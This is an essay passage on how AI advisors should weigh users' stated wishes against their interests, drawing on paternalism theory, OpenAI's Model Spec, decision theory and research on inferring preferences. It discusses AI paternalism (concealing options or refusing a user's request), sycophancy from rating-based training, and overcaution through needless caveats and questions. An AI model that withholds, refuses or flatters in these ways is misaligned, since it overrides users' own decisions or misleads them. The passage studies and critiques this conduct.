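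In a made-up example, a nurse cares about career and family. She could become a ward manager (8 for career, 3 for family), stay where she is (5 and 7) or move to another hospital (4 and 6). Staying scores higher than moving on both goals, so M contains only the manager's job and her present one. An advisor that conceals the manager's job until applications have closed violates the second condition, even if it is convinced that she would be happier spending more time at home. An advisor that finds her a manager's job with shorter shifts (8 and 5) has assisted her. The model doesn't rank the original manager's job against her present one. London and Heidari deliberately avoid combining the goals into a single score, so she has to decide what to give up.

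London and Heidari also distinguish v from u, the passing preferences that people sometimes act on. For trivial choices, it doesn't matter which of the two a person follows. When someone follows u against v in an important choice, they call it a breakdown in agency. Their distinction is close to Harsanyi's between manifest and true preferences, and it raises the same question of how to tell the two apart.

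Their test for paternalism starts from an example. Two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he jumps onto the downtown train, and the other drags him off. This is justified, London and Heidari argue, because it meets four conditions:

1. The helper knows what the person would choose if he were well informed and thinking about his own values.
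2. The person is ignorant of a fact that would lead him to choose it.
3. There is no way to inform him so that he can choose for himself.
4. The means are proportionate. Injuring him or stopping the whole train would not be.

If any of these conditions is not met, the paternalism is unjustified. For example, an adult child who installs a monitoring system for an elderly parent does not meet the first condition if the parent values privacy more than safety.

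An AI advisor in a chat window will almost always fail to meet the third condition. The friend on the platform has no time to explain, but an advisor that acts only by writing messages can nearly always include the missing fact. If the user is about to miss a flight, it can say so. London and Heidari themselves want AI systems to avoid paternalism wherever possible, partly because a system's estimate of someone's values will often be wrong.

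The second condition is hard to meet in the smoker's case, because she isn't ignorant of anything. The closest example in the paper is software that stops people from sending emails while drunk. Its users aren't necessarily ignorant either, but London and Heidari accept the software because people install it themselves, for a limited time and purpose. (On Dworkin's definition this may not be paternalism, since the person has consented.) By the same reasoning, an advisor could withhold the shop's address if the woman had asked it last week to do so. Without such an arrangement, refusing her isn't justified under the model.

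### A mode for wellbeing

The most direct recent proposal also relies on consent given in advance. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that companies should offer at least one widely accessible mode optimised for users' long-term wellbeing, which users would have to opt into. They would keep ordinary training on ratings as the default, and they consider it reasonable for tasks like coding and summarising, where people can judge success at once. But they object that the same training encourages sycophancy when people ask about relationships, habits and hard decisions.

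In the new mode, users would choose a role for the model. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. When the model disagrees, it should briefly explain why, citing the user's stated goals or evidence. The user could overrule it or switch roles at any time.

To find out whether the mode works, companies would contact consenting users days or weeks after a conversation. They would measure:

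- whether users regret what they did
- whether they have made progress towards their goals
- whether they see their situation more clearly
- how they score on established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, absorption in activities, relationships, meaning and accomplishment
- outcomes specific to the decision

Such slow and sparse results are hard to use in training. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is comforting each time, and no single reply looks like a failure, but weeks of such replies can lead the person to put off an honest look at the relationship. The remedy that takes the fewest resources is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the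 user to tolerate uncertainty. Training a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out takes more. Comparing whole conversations by their results, and preferring those that end in less regret, takes the most.

Anderson and colleagues expect the charge of paternalism and answer that users are free to opt in, overrule and leave. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. But their comparison with a parent who refuses a child's demands for candy doesn't help their case. Infante and colleagues use almost the same example, a parent limiting a two-year-old's chocolate, to illustrate open paternalism, because the child isn't mistaken about what it wants. A coach an adult has hired and can dismiss is a much better comparison.

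I'm more worried about the measurements. Thomas would report little regret whichever way his doctor had steered him, so low regret could mean that the advice was good or only that it was persuasive. Someone may also regret a sensible risk because it turned out badly. Progress towards goals has a similar weakness if the advisor helped choose them. Questionnaires about life as a whole are harder to game in this way, but a single conversation will rarely change the answers noticeably. Anderson and colleagues concede that measurement is hard, and reply that companies already train on proxies such as engagement, which also affect people's lives without anyone auditing the effects. That is a fair reason to start collecting the data, but not yet to trust a model trained on it.

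Given the resignation message, an advisor that followed this view would start from the user's priorities, the home and the stable income, and would try to find out whether the user has another job before writing anything. If not, it would recommend staying until the user has one, and might offer to draft a request for a meeting about promotion instead. It should press harder the more confident it is that the user still has those priorities.

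## The case for raising concerns and leaving the decision to the user

On the third view, the advisor tells the user what it has noticed, asks a question if the answer would change its reply, and then does what the user decides. This view differs from the second in what the advisor does after the user has heard the concern. If the woman who is giving up smoking replies that she remembers deciding to quit and wants the cigarettes anyway, this advisor gives her the address.

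The main argument for this view is that the advisor and the user each know something the other doesn't. The advisor may have seen that the ticket is for Friday, while the user knows whether the trip has since changed. The advisor can mention the date in one sentence, and the user then has both facts and is usually the better informed of the two. Mill's argument from knowledge is weak when the advisor has a fact the user lacks, but much stronger once the advisor shares it.

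### Four kinds of doctor

Doctors had this debate long before chat models existed. In *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), the American physicians Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four ways of advising a patient:

- **Paternalistic.** The doctor works out what is best and presents selected information that will lead the patient to agree.
- **Informative.** The doctor supplies all the relevant facts and carries out whatever the patient chooses. This assumes that patients already know their own values and lack only facts.
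- **Interpretive.** The doctor assumes that the patient's values may be vague or in conflict, and helps the patient work out what they are and which treatment fits them.
- **Deliberative.** The doctor also discusses which health-related values are worth having and argues for some of them, but does not coerce the patient.

An advisor that only answers the question does less than even the informative doctor, who volunteers facts the patient never asked about. The middle view combines the informative and interpretive models. Mentioning the Friday ticket fits the informative model. The resignation letter calls for a more interpretive response, because the user has expressed two aims that may conflict and hasn't said which takes priority.

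The middle view stops short of the deliberative model, which the Emanuels considered ideal. They accepted that other models suit some situations, such as an emergency that leaves no time for consent, but they thought a caring doctor should be willing to recommend and persuade. That willingness is reasonable in a doctor but more troubling in a chat model, because a patient can find another doctor with different values, while one model would be arguing for the same values with hundreds of millions of people.

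### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec turns much of the middle view into instructions. The October 2025 version's rule on the letter and spirit of instructions compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's best interests but respects the user's final decision. Under the same rule, the model can suggest ways for a user to approach a peer they are having trouble with, but it must never message the peer on its own initiative.

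Another rule forbids the model to pursue goals that its instructions don't entail, including raising OpenAI's revenue and enforcing morality. In one example, a user on the free plan is curious about upgrading but short of money, and mostly wants quick coding hints and help with emails. The approved reply compares the plans and points out that the free one may be enough. This rule also marks a difference from the second view. An advisor can mention the savings for a home because the user brought them up, but it can't adopt the user's financial security as its own goal and work towards it across conversations.

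When a request is ambiguous, the model starts from three assumptions:

1. The user's goals and preferences are similar to those of an average, reasonable person.
2. The user means well.
3. The user has a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness, the pursuit of truth and the flourishing of humanity.

The first assumption spares people trivial questions, such as whether they want to keep paying the rent. The third is more surprising, because it attributes ideals to people who may never have mentioned them. OpenAI limits the damage by treating all three assumptions as defaults, which can't override an instruction.

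When the model can act as well as write, it also has to agree with the user on what it may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and check. Before booking a business trip to London, for instance, the model proposes a budget of $4,000, a hotel near Canary Wharf and a limit of 24 hours for the bookings, and asks whether that sounds right. It can ask for a wider scope, but it may not go beyond the agreed one even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. So a model with access to the resigning user's email account could not write to the manager to propose a meeting about promotion.

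When OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models also need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgment where their instructions don't cover the situation. One of the new version's five underlying values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves" (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and wants the model to understand what people actually want.

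The new text rules out a move towards the second view, though the change could sound like one. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against two opposite failures. A model that follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, is least useful in situations the user didn't foresee. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. The model can mention the possible regret and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually conclude as "a decision the user has already made".

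This last instruction is a direct answer to Harsanyi and Railton. Even if an advisor correctly estimates what the user would want with full information, that estimate only gives the advisor a reason to speak, and the user still has to decide.

Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email is arguably one of these examples, since almost everyone agrees that such an email is worth a second look. OpenAI also admits that its models, which learn the document partly by training on it, do not yet fully reflect it.

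### The ruling on the resignation letter

The resignation case is harder, and OpenAI takes a definite position on it in the October 2025 version, under the heading "Highlight possible misalignments". A misalignment here is a conflict between what a user asks for and the user's broader goals. For example, someone who has spent hours debugging a minor part of a large project might be glad to hear of a temporary workaround. OpenAI tells the model not to push back without a real reason for concern, and never to manipulate users towards what the model thinks their long-term goals are.

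OpenAI rules that the model complies if it pauses before drafting the letter to remind the user of the home and the stable income. Writing it without doing so is a violation.

Pausing to raise a concern is compatible with the middle view only if any answer from the user ends the pause, including one that gives no reason. Suppose the user replies, "I know. Write it." If the advisor then writes the letter, the user has made the decision and lost perhaps half a minute. If the advisor wants a reason first, or suggests sleeping on it, the user is now asking for permission.

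Even a pause like this puts some pressure on the user, because the advisor is withholding something they want until they respond to its concern. A friend helping with the letter might find that a little rude. The advisor could instead write the letter and put one line above it: "You told me earlier that the new home and a steady income came first, so you may want to check that you have something lined up before you send this." Both replies give the user the same information, but the second also gives them the letter.

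Providing the letter with a note seems to fit OpenAI's other rules better than the company's own ruling does. Those rules reserve the most caution for actions that are hard to undo, and a draft has no effect until someone sends it. The user planned to resign the next day, so they would see the note before resigning. If the advisor could send the letter itself, it should stop before doing so, because an employer may not let someone take back a resignation.

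Pausing to ask before writing the letter also has advantages. People who receive a finished letter may skip the note above it, and having the letter ready makes it easier to act on an impulse. The user's answer could also change the letter, since someone with no other job to go to may decide to cut the complaint about promotions to keep a good reference.

The rule behind the ruling, "Highlight possible misalignments", also has little authority. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it as a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the February 2025 version of the spec. A user can override a guideline implicitly. For instance, a request for a realistic pirate voice overrides the guideline against swearing. By the same logic, a user who announces "quitting tomorrow" may already have signalled that the decision is made. OpenAI evidently doesn't read the message that way, but it's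 a natural reading, and a user who added "I've thought about this for months" would surely have overridden the guideline.

### When a question is worth asking

Neither an advisor that asks about everything nor one that never asks would be much use. A simple calculation from decision theory helps to draw the line. Suppose a request has a likeliest reading, which is correct with probability *p*. Acting on a wrong reading costs the user *L*, and a question costs *c* in time and irritation. If the advisor guesses, it will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, the cost is *c*. The advisor should therefore ask when

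(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

For example, a user asks for a flight recommendation for "next Friday", which could mean the coming Friday or the one after. The advisor is 80 percent confident that the user means the coming one (*p* = 0.8), and the inconvenience of answering a question counts as a loss of 1 unit (*c* = 1). If the user is about to buy a nonrefundable ticket, a wrong guess might mean a loss of 10 units (*L* = 10). The expected loss from guessing is then 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than 1, so the advisor should ask. If the user is only comparing prices, *L* might be 3. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the advisor should guess and state the date it assumed, so that the user can correct it. With these values of *p* and *c*, asking and guessing are equally good when *L* is 5.

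The calculation assumes that a correct guess has no downside and that the question is equally annoying whichever reading is correct. It also needs an accurate *p*. An advisor that is 95 percent certain when it should be 80 percent certain will put the expected cost of guessing on the expensive ticket at 0.5 and won't ask.

A deeper problem is that someone has to choose *L*. How bad it would be to go six months without pay depends on how much the user minds risk, and the middle view is supposed to leave such judgments to the user. The advisor still has to estimate *L* roughly, because it must decide whether to speak before it knows what the user thinks. But this estimate only determines whether the advisor asks the user a question, while on the second view a similar estimate could determine whether the user gets the letter.

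The most important assumption is that the answer settles the matter. Often it doesn't. Let *q* be the probability that the answer tells the advisor which reading is correct, and suppose that otherwise it has to guess as before. Asking then costs *c* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*L*, and the condition becomes

*q*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

For the expensive ticket, *q* has to be greater than one half. "Do you mean the 6th or the 13th?" easily meets that threshold, but "Are you sure?" probably doesn't, because people who are about to make a mistake usually are sure.

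The same reasoning can compare OpenAI's pause with writing the letter and adding a note. Let *p* = 0.8 be the probability that the user has settled on resigning, and let *L* = 10 be the loss from helping someone resign who would have changed their mind after a reminder. Writing the letter without comment has an expected loss of 2. Suppose that a pause would make 90 percent of the unsettled users reconsider, and a note above the letter only 60 percent. The expected loss is then 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2 for the pause and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the note, if reading the note takes almost no effort, so the note is better. If the note made only 20 percent reconsider, its expected loss would be 1.6 and OpenAI's ruling would be right. These percentages are invented, but they show that the disagreement is about how much more often a pause makes unsettled users reconsider than a note does. In this example, the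 pause is better only if its success rate is more than 50 percentage points higher than the note's.

### Choosing what to mention

Critics can object that choosing which concerns to raise already steers the user. Suppose the user had also complained for months about sleeping badly because of the job. Mentioning only the savings would favor staying, while mentioning only the sleep would favor leaving. In either case, the advisor could truthfully claim that it left the decision to the user. The choice of concerns can matter a lot for someone like Sunstein's patient Thomas, who would accept whichever recommendation his doctor gave.

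The Emanuels saw a similar danger in the interpretive model. Doctors may impose their own values while believing they are only describing the patient's, and a patient overwhelmed by illness may accept the description too readily. OpenAI's third default assumption carries the same risk. An advisor with a weak preference for self-actualization might favour quitting a dead-end job, even when the user's stated priorities are reasons to keep the salary. OpenAI gives precedence to evidence about the actual user, so the stated priorities should decide the advice here. But if the user had never mentioned a home, the advisor would have only its ideals to rely on.

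OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) says the company wants its models to help people make their own best decisions without steering them with an agenda. Even without an agenda, a model's choice of which concerns to raise isn't neutral. Staying silent isn't neutral either, since the user then decides based on whatever they happen to have in mind.

An advisor can still make its influence fairer by favoring concerns the user has expressed over those it finds important itself, and by mentioning the sleep along with the savings. It can also check for bias by reversing the case. For example, a user who once called recognition at work a top priority might ask for help with a cheerful message accepting another year without a promotion. An advisor that would write this message without comment, but raises concerns about the resignation, is biased towards caution. A single user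 could hardly detect this bias, because each reminder looks reasonable on its own.

Memory makes it harder to choose which concerns to raise, because an advisor that remembers a year of conversations can find support for almost any concern. The October 2026 version of the Spec adds a subsection on how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people want. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to a user's history but not overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of the request. For the resignation letter, this suggests presenting the home as a plan the user once mentioned rather than something the user wants now, because the plan may be out of date.

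### Caveats that people stop reading

Another objection is that people get tired of being warned. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of the models in ChatGPT, to reduce unnecessary caveats and dead ends that interrupted conversations. OpenAI said the update reflected user feedback. This is good evidence that caveats annoy people, but it doesn't show which caveats were useless, since a warning can be both irritating and correct.

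Needless questions may do more harm by forming bad habits than by irritating users. According to the rule on agreed scope, users may learn to confirm everything automatically if a model keeps asking them to confirm trivial actions. The calculation above misses this effect because it treats each question separately. A needless question today makes users pay less attention to the next one, so its total harm is greater than *c*. If an advisor adds a line about savings to every message about work, the user will have learned to skip that line by the time they ask for help with a resignation letter.

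The obvious remedy is to raise a concern once, briefly, and only when a lot depends on it. If the user says the home no longer matters, the advisor should remember that as carefully as it remembered the home. But some users will miss the only warning they get, so someone who holds the second view would want the advisor to repeat itself when the stakes are high enough. On the middle view, the advisor may repeat itself if something new has come up, such as the user mentioning a loan, but not merely because the user didn't take its advice.

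### Questions the user can't answer

An assistant that asks "What do you really want?" also assumes that the user knows the answer, and leaves them with the hardest part of the problem. Someone who has just come out of a bad meeting may not know whether a stable income is still a priority.

Sometimes asking a better question is enough. "Do you have another job to go to?" and "How many months would your savings last?" are much easier to answer, and the answers help the user see what the choice involves. The interpretive doctor works in roughly this way, because patients may need help finding out what they value.

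Other users answer confidently and are wrong. A user who believes their savings would cover six months, when they would really cover two, will say yes if asked whether they can afford to resign. The advisor would do better to show the calculation, or to ask for the monthly rent and the balance and work it out. A statement can also replace a question that would apply to very few people. An advisor that tells someone how much ibuprofen to take can add that people on blood thinners should speak to a doctor or pharmacist before taking it, instead of first asking every user about blood thinners. Most readers would need only a few seconds to read the warning.

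If the advisor asks the woman who wants cigarettes which of her two desires she should act on, she may not know yet. On the middle view, the advisor mentions the three weeks she has managed so far, perhaps offers to help her get through the next hour, and gives her the address if she still asks for it. A defender of the second view will reply that her craving would then determine the decision. A defender of the middle view can use Feinberg's test and allow a longer pause when the choice is clearly not voluntary. But a bad day and a craving are rarely enough to show that, and the advisor has only her messages to judge by.

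## Can an advisor infer what someone needs?

Depending on which of the three views it takes, an advisor has to estimate what the user meant, what they have overlooked or what their interests are. It can't observe any of these, and its only evidence is what people write and do.

People face the same problem with one another, and cognitive scientists have studied how they solve it. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish forward models, which predict what someone will do from their beliefs and desires, from inverse models, which infer those beliefs and desires from what the person did. If someone wants a burger and believes there is a burger place down the street, a forward model predicts that they will walk that way. An observer who sees them walking that way can use the same prediction in reverse to guess what they want.

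### Reasoning backwards from a choice

In the standard forward model, the probability that a person chooses option *a* is

P(*a*) ∝ exp(β × *u*(*a*)).

Here *u*(*a*) is how much the person values the option, and β is how reliably they choose what they value. Suppose someone values staying in a job at 1 and leaving at 0. If β is 0, they choose at random, so the probability that they stay is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if β is 1 and 95 percent if β is 3. Researchers call this noisy rationality because the person's mistakes are random.

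With Bayes' rule, an advisor can use the model to infer an explanation from behaviour. The probability of an explanation after seeing the behaviour is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of the behaviour if the explanation is true. Suppose the resignation message has only two possible explanations, a settled plan and passing anger, and the advisor starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. (All the figures here are invented.) It estimates that an angry user would write such a message with probability 0.6, and a user with a settled plan with probability 0.3. The products are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for anger and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for a plan. Dividing each by their sum, 0.45, gives probabilities of two-thirds for anger and one-third for a plan.

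The advisor would reach the same answer with 0.06 and 0.03 as with 0.6 and 0.3, because the ratio is the same. The starting probabilities matter just as much. If four in five users who talk about resigning have a settled plan, the odds of anger start at 1 to 4. The message doubles them to 1 to 2, which gives anger a probability of one-third.

The answer to a question can be far more informative than the user's message. Suppose the advisor asks whether the user has another job to go to, and 80 percent of users with a settled plan do, but only 10 percent of angry users do. If the advisor began with even odds and the message raised the odds of anger to 2 to 1, a yes lowers them to 1 to 4, or a probability of 20 percent. This is the kind of answer that justifies asking under the earlier rule.

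The calculation divides all the probability among the explanations the advisor has thought of. If the user wants a letter to show the manager as a bargaining threat, an advisor that considers only anger and plans will never discover this by updating the probabilities of those two explanations. Even if the advisor correctly concludes that the user is angry, it still doesn't know what the user needs, because an angry person may have good reasons to leave.

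Inverse planning applies Bayes' rule in this way to whole sequences of actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related technique, an algorithm takes observed behaviour and searches for a reward function (a score for each situation and action) that the behaviour would maximise or nearly maximise. Both depend on the forward model, and they can go wrong if it treats people's mistakes as random, because often they aren't. Someone who has smoked every evening for ten years and regretted it every morning has, by her own account, made the same mistake thousands of times. An algorithm that models all errors as random will infer that she strongly prefers to smoke.

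Better forward models are available. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition to predict how people choose between pairs of gambles. With data on only 90 pairs, models built by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. Researchers later collected choices on more than 10,000 pairs, and a neural network with no built-in psychological theory predicted them better than every existing theory. One might hope that enough data will solve the inverse problem too.

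### What no amount of behaviour can show

Simple algebra shows why it won't. The person who values staying at 1 and leaving at 0, with β = 1, stays with a probability of 73 percent. Reversing the signs of both β and *u* makes staying worth −1 and β equal to −1, while leaving is still worth 0. Since (−1) × (−1) = 1, the exponent for staying hasn't changed, and the probability is still 73 percent.

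One person likes their job and usually chooses what they prefer, while another dislikes the same job and usually chooses what they like less. An advisor should help the first person stay and the second leave. But both make each choice with the same probability, so the advisor can't tell them apart by observing their choices, however long it watches.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper discussed next, uses theories in physics to make the point. If two theories make identical predictions, evidence can never change their relative probability. This hardly matters in physics, where either theory works for making predictions, but it is a serious problem for an advisor, which has to act on one set of preferences or its opposite.

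*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the general result. It splits a person into a reward function *R*, which describes what they want, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the observed behaviour π if *p*(*R*) = π. The paper assumes that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help.

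Even then, any reward function at all fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces π whatever the person wants. Three strange explanations are always available, and for the woman who smokes they would be these:

- She wants nothing, and simply behaves this way.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and is perfectly rational.
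- She wants to avoid everything she does, and is perfectly irrational.

An advisor that guesses wrong about what someone wants can do them a lot of harm. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the advisor follows, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function compatible with the person's behavior. Regret here means how much worse the person does than if the advisor had known what they wanted.

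The paper mainly argues that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do with this sort of problem, doesn't help here. It measures an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The three strange ones contain almost nothing else, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the signs of a sensible explanation adds only a few symbols, so the reversed version is about as simple as the original.

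A sensible explanation is probably more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include that difference. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples, but the sign reversal does not rely on conjecture. All the claims about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language.

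People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they didn't learn from observation, about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The weakest useful one is that β is positive, meaning that people tend to pursue what they want, and it is enough to rule out the reversed explanation.

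An advisor can infer more by making stronger assumptions. For example, someone might take $5 today over $10 tomorrow, but prefer $10 next Sunday to $5 the day before. If we assume that the pull of "today" is a distortion, the second choice shows what the person wants, and the first shows how strong the distortion is. Without that assumption, the person may simply care more about having money today. Economists estimate the size of such effects from data, but the data don't establish that the effects are distortions.

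The woman who has given up smoking poses the same problem. An advisor that treats cravings as distortions will infer that she wants to quit, while one that doesn't will infer that she wants to quit on some days and smoke on others. More observation would help the advisor predict when she will want to smoke, but it wouldn't settle which desire to serve.

The theorem also applies if the advisor asks her what she wants, because her answer is another piece of behaviour. It counts as evidence only if the advisor assumes that people usually say what they want and have some idea of what it is. That's a reasonable assumption, and nobody could have a conversation without it. An advisor can still infer a lot about what someone needs, but the developer has to supply some of the premises and should be able to say what they are.

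### When the person can teach the advisor

Inferring what someone needs is easier when they ask for advice than when an advisor only watches them go about their life, because people who ask are trying to make themselves understood.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a theory around this difference. They saw two faults in having a robot learn a human's reward function by watching. First, a robot that watches someone enjoy coffee every morning might start trying to get coffee for itself. Giving the robot a fixed aim of serving the human easily solves this. Second, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is, and a good learner would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

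They therefore defined a game, now usually called an assistance game, with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it sees what the human does. The robot's learning and the human's teaching don't have to be programmed in, because both players get more reward when the robot learns about θ and the human helps it learn.

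In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of either item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 1.00, but the robot learns that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55).

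Real people also teach when they know that someone is trying to learn. Ho and Griffiths report an experiment in which participants moved through a grid while avoiding tiles that lost them points. Some were told only to do the task, while others were also told to show an observer which tiles were good and bad. An algorithm estimated the rewards more accurately from the second group's moves. A user who adds "I've thought about this for months" to a request for a resignation letter is doing the same thing. The remark makes no difference to the letter, but the advisor can learn a lot from it about how to interpret the request.

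In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that regret was lowest when the robot expected the human to be moderately rational. A robot learns nothing from behaviour it expects to be random, and if it expects perfection, it can't distinguish between the many goals that would lead to the same action.

Assistance games are hard to solve even in theory. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version in which the two players interact repeatedly, and gives efficient algorithms whose reward approaches 1 − 1/*e* (about 63 percent) of that of the best joint strategy in hindsight. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. This limit applies to the worst case, so everyday requests may be much easier.

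For advice, the more serious difficulty is that the human in the game knows θ, and θ never changes. These assumptions fit a user who wants a yoga class and forgot to name the city, but not Sunstein's patient Thomas, who had no preference about the operation until his doctor recommended it, or the woman whose wishes change with her cravings. Some researchers have modeled users with inconsistent preferences, mostly for recommender systems.

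### Predicting what people do, or what they want

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that the builders of most algorithms have overlooked the difficulty of inferring what people want from what they do. They imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. This works well for milk. But the owner can't resist Doritos and has been keeping only small bags in the house. The small bags run out quickly, so the pantry orders bigger ones, which fits what the owner will eat rather than what the owner wants.

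They call inferring a mental state from data that record only behaviour an inversion problem, and compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return, but interpreting that time requires a physical model of how sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Similarly, an algorithm needs a psychological model of how wants become behaviour. Without that model, more data will improve predictions of what people do but won't reveal what they want.

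The problem also affects algorithms that imitate experts. Radiologists may make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A system that learns to predict what radiologists write will also learn the judgments they make when tired, and its developers typically don't record how long each radiologist had been working. An advisor that learns from what people tell each other in online forums presumably has the same problem.

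Their best evidence comes from an audit of Facebook. The algorithm that ranks feed posts placed those by friends of another race or religion lower, even after the auditors accounted for how interested the user was in the content. When asked, users said they valued these posts about as much as posts by friends of their own race or religion. The algorithm that suggests new friends, where people choose more deliberately, didn't show the same bias. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias, which fits the explanation that the feed algorithm learned it from quick, automatic clicks.

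Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using several kinds of behaviour as evidence, since reading an article to the end is more deliberate than clicking on it. They also suggest surveying a small number of people about what they want on reflection, learning how their answers relate to their behaviour, and applying the result to everyone else. If 50-year-old owners of an automated pantry regret eating Doritos and 18-year-old athletes mostly don't, its designers can adjust its orders without interviewing every customer. Even partial success would be useful, because a pantry designed to allow for more than one reason for the empty Doritos bags would be better than one that responded by ordering a bigger bag.

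These proposals are sensible, but they rely on a normative assumption. In a footnote, the paper defines preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and says that nobody can measure true preferences. That definition favours what people say in surveys over what they do. Most people would accept this when the choice is whether to eat Doritos, but it is less obviously right for someone who tells a survey they ought to read more about politics and is happier reading about football.

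### How well language models do it

A language model has already learned many of these assumptions from an enormous amount of writing by people who share them. A user doesn't have to tell it that people generally dislike missing flights. How well it applies such knowledge to a particular person is an empirical question.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. Three human annotators had to approve every aspect of each story. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each model is asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and, once she has paid, whether that was reasonable.

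The best models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right more than 95 percent of the time about what the characters knew. Many of the same models scored at least 30 percentage points lower on predicting what the characters would do, and often lower still on judging that behaviour. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87 percent on knowledge, 24 percent on behaviour and 17 percent on judgment. Those last two scores are well below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, so the model was making a consistent error, apparently answering as if Mary knew what the reader knows. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, did much better on behaviour, scoring 84 percent.

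An advisor with this weakness could recognise that a traveller has the wrong day in mind and still write the packing list. A later version of the paper added GPT-5, which showed the same gap between knowledge and behaviour. Much stronger models have since been released, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. Testing whether models use the mental states they infer is still worthwhile.

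More recent work trains models to make such inferences. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid the need for labelled examples, because reliable labels for what people were thinking are scarce. Given a person's actions, the model generates several hypotheses about their goal and assigns each a probability. Training rewards it for hypotheses that make the observed actions likely, for hypotheses that were plausible to begin with, and for spreading its probabilities widely, which discourages it from settling on one answer too early.

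The plausibility part applies a normative assumption. Without it, the model could score highly by inferring that the person wants every object in the house, because that would explain any action. In the household experiments, a large language model judged plausibility.

On a test about people searching for objects at home, training raised the accuracy of the small model Llama-3.2-3B from 34.8 to 77.8 percent. AutoToM, an earlier method that builds an explicit model of the person and reasons through it for each question, reached 80.2 percent with Google's Gemini 3 Flash but only 51 percent with Llama-3.2-3B. The trained model came close to the best score with a tiny fraction of the usual computation. In a simpler grid world, a trained 4-billion-parameter model was right 95 percent of the time, compared with 83.7 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

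Zhang and colleagues also measured whether the inferences helped anyone. A helper watched a person do chores in a simulated apartment, guessed the person's goal and fetched things. The table shows how much faster the work went than when the person worked alone. The human results come from 12 students who each completed four tasks.

| Model guessing the goal | Simulated people | Human participants |
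|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after MindZero training | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7% | 23.4% |

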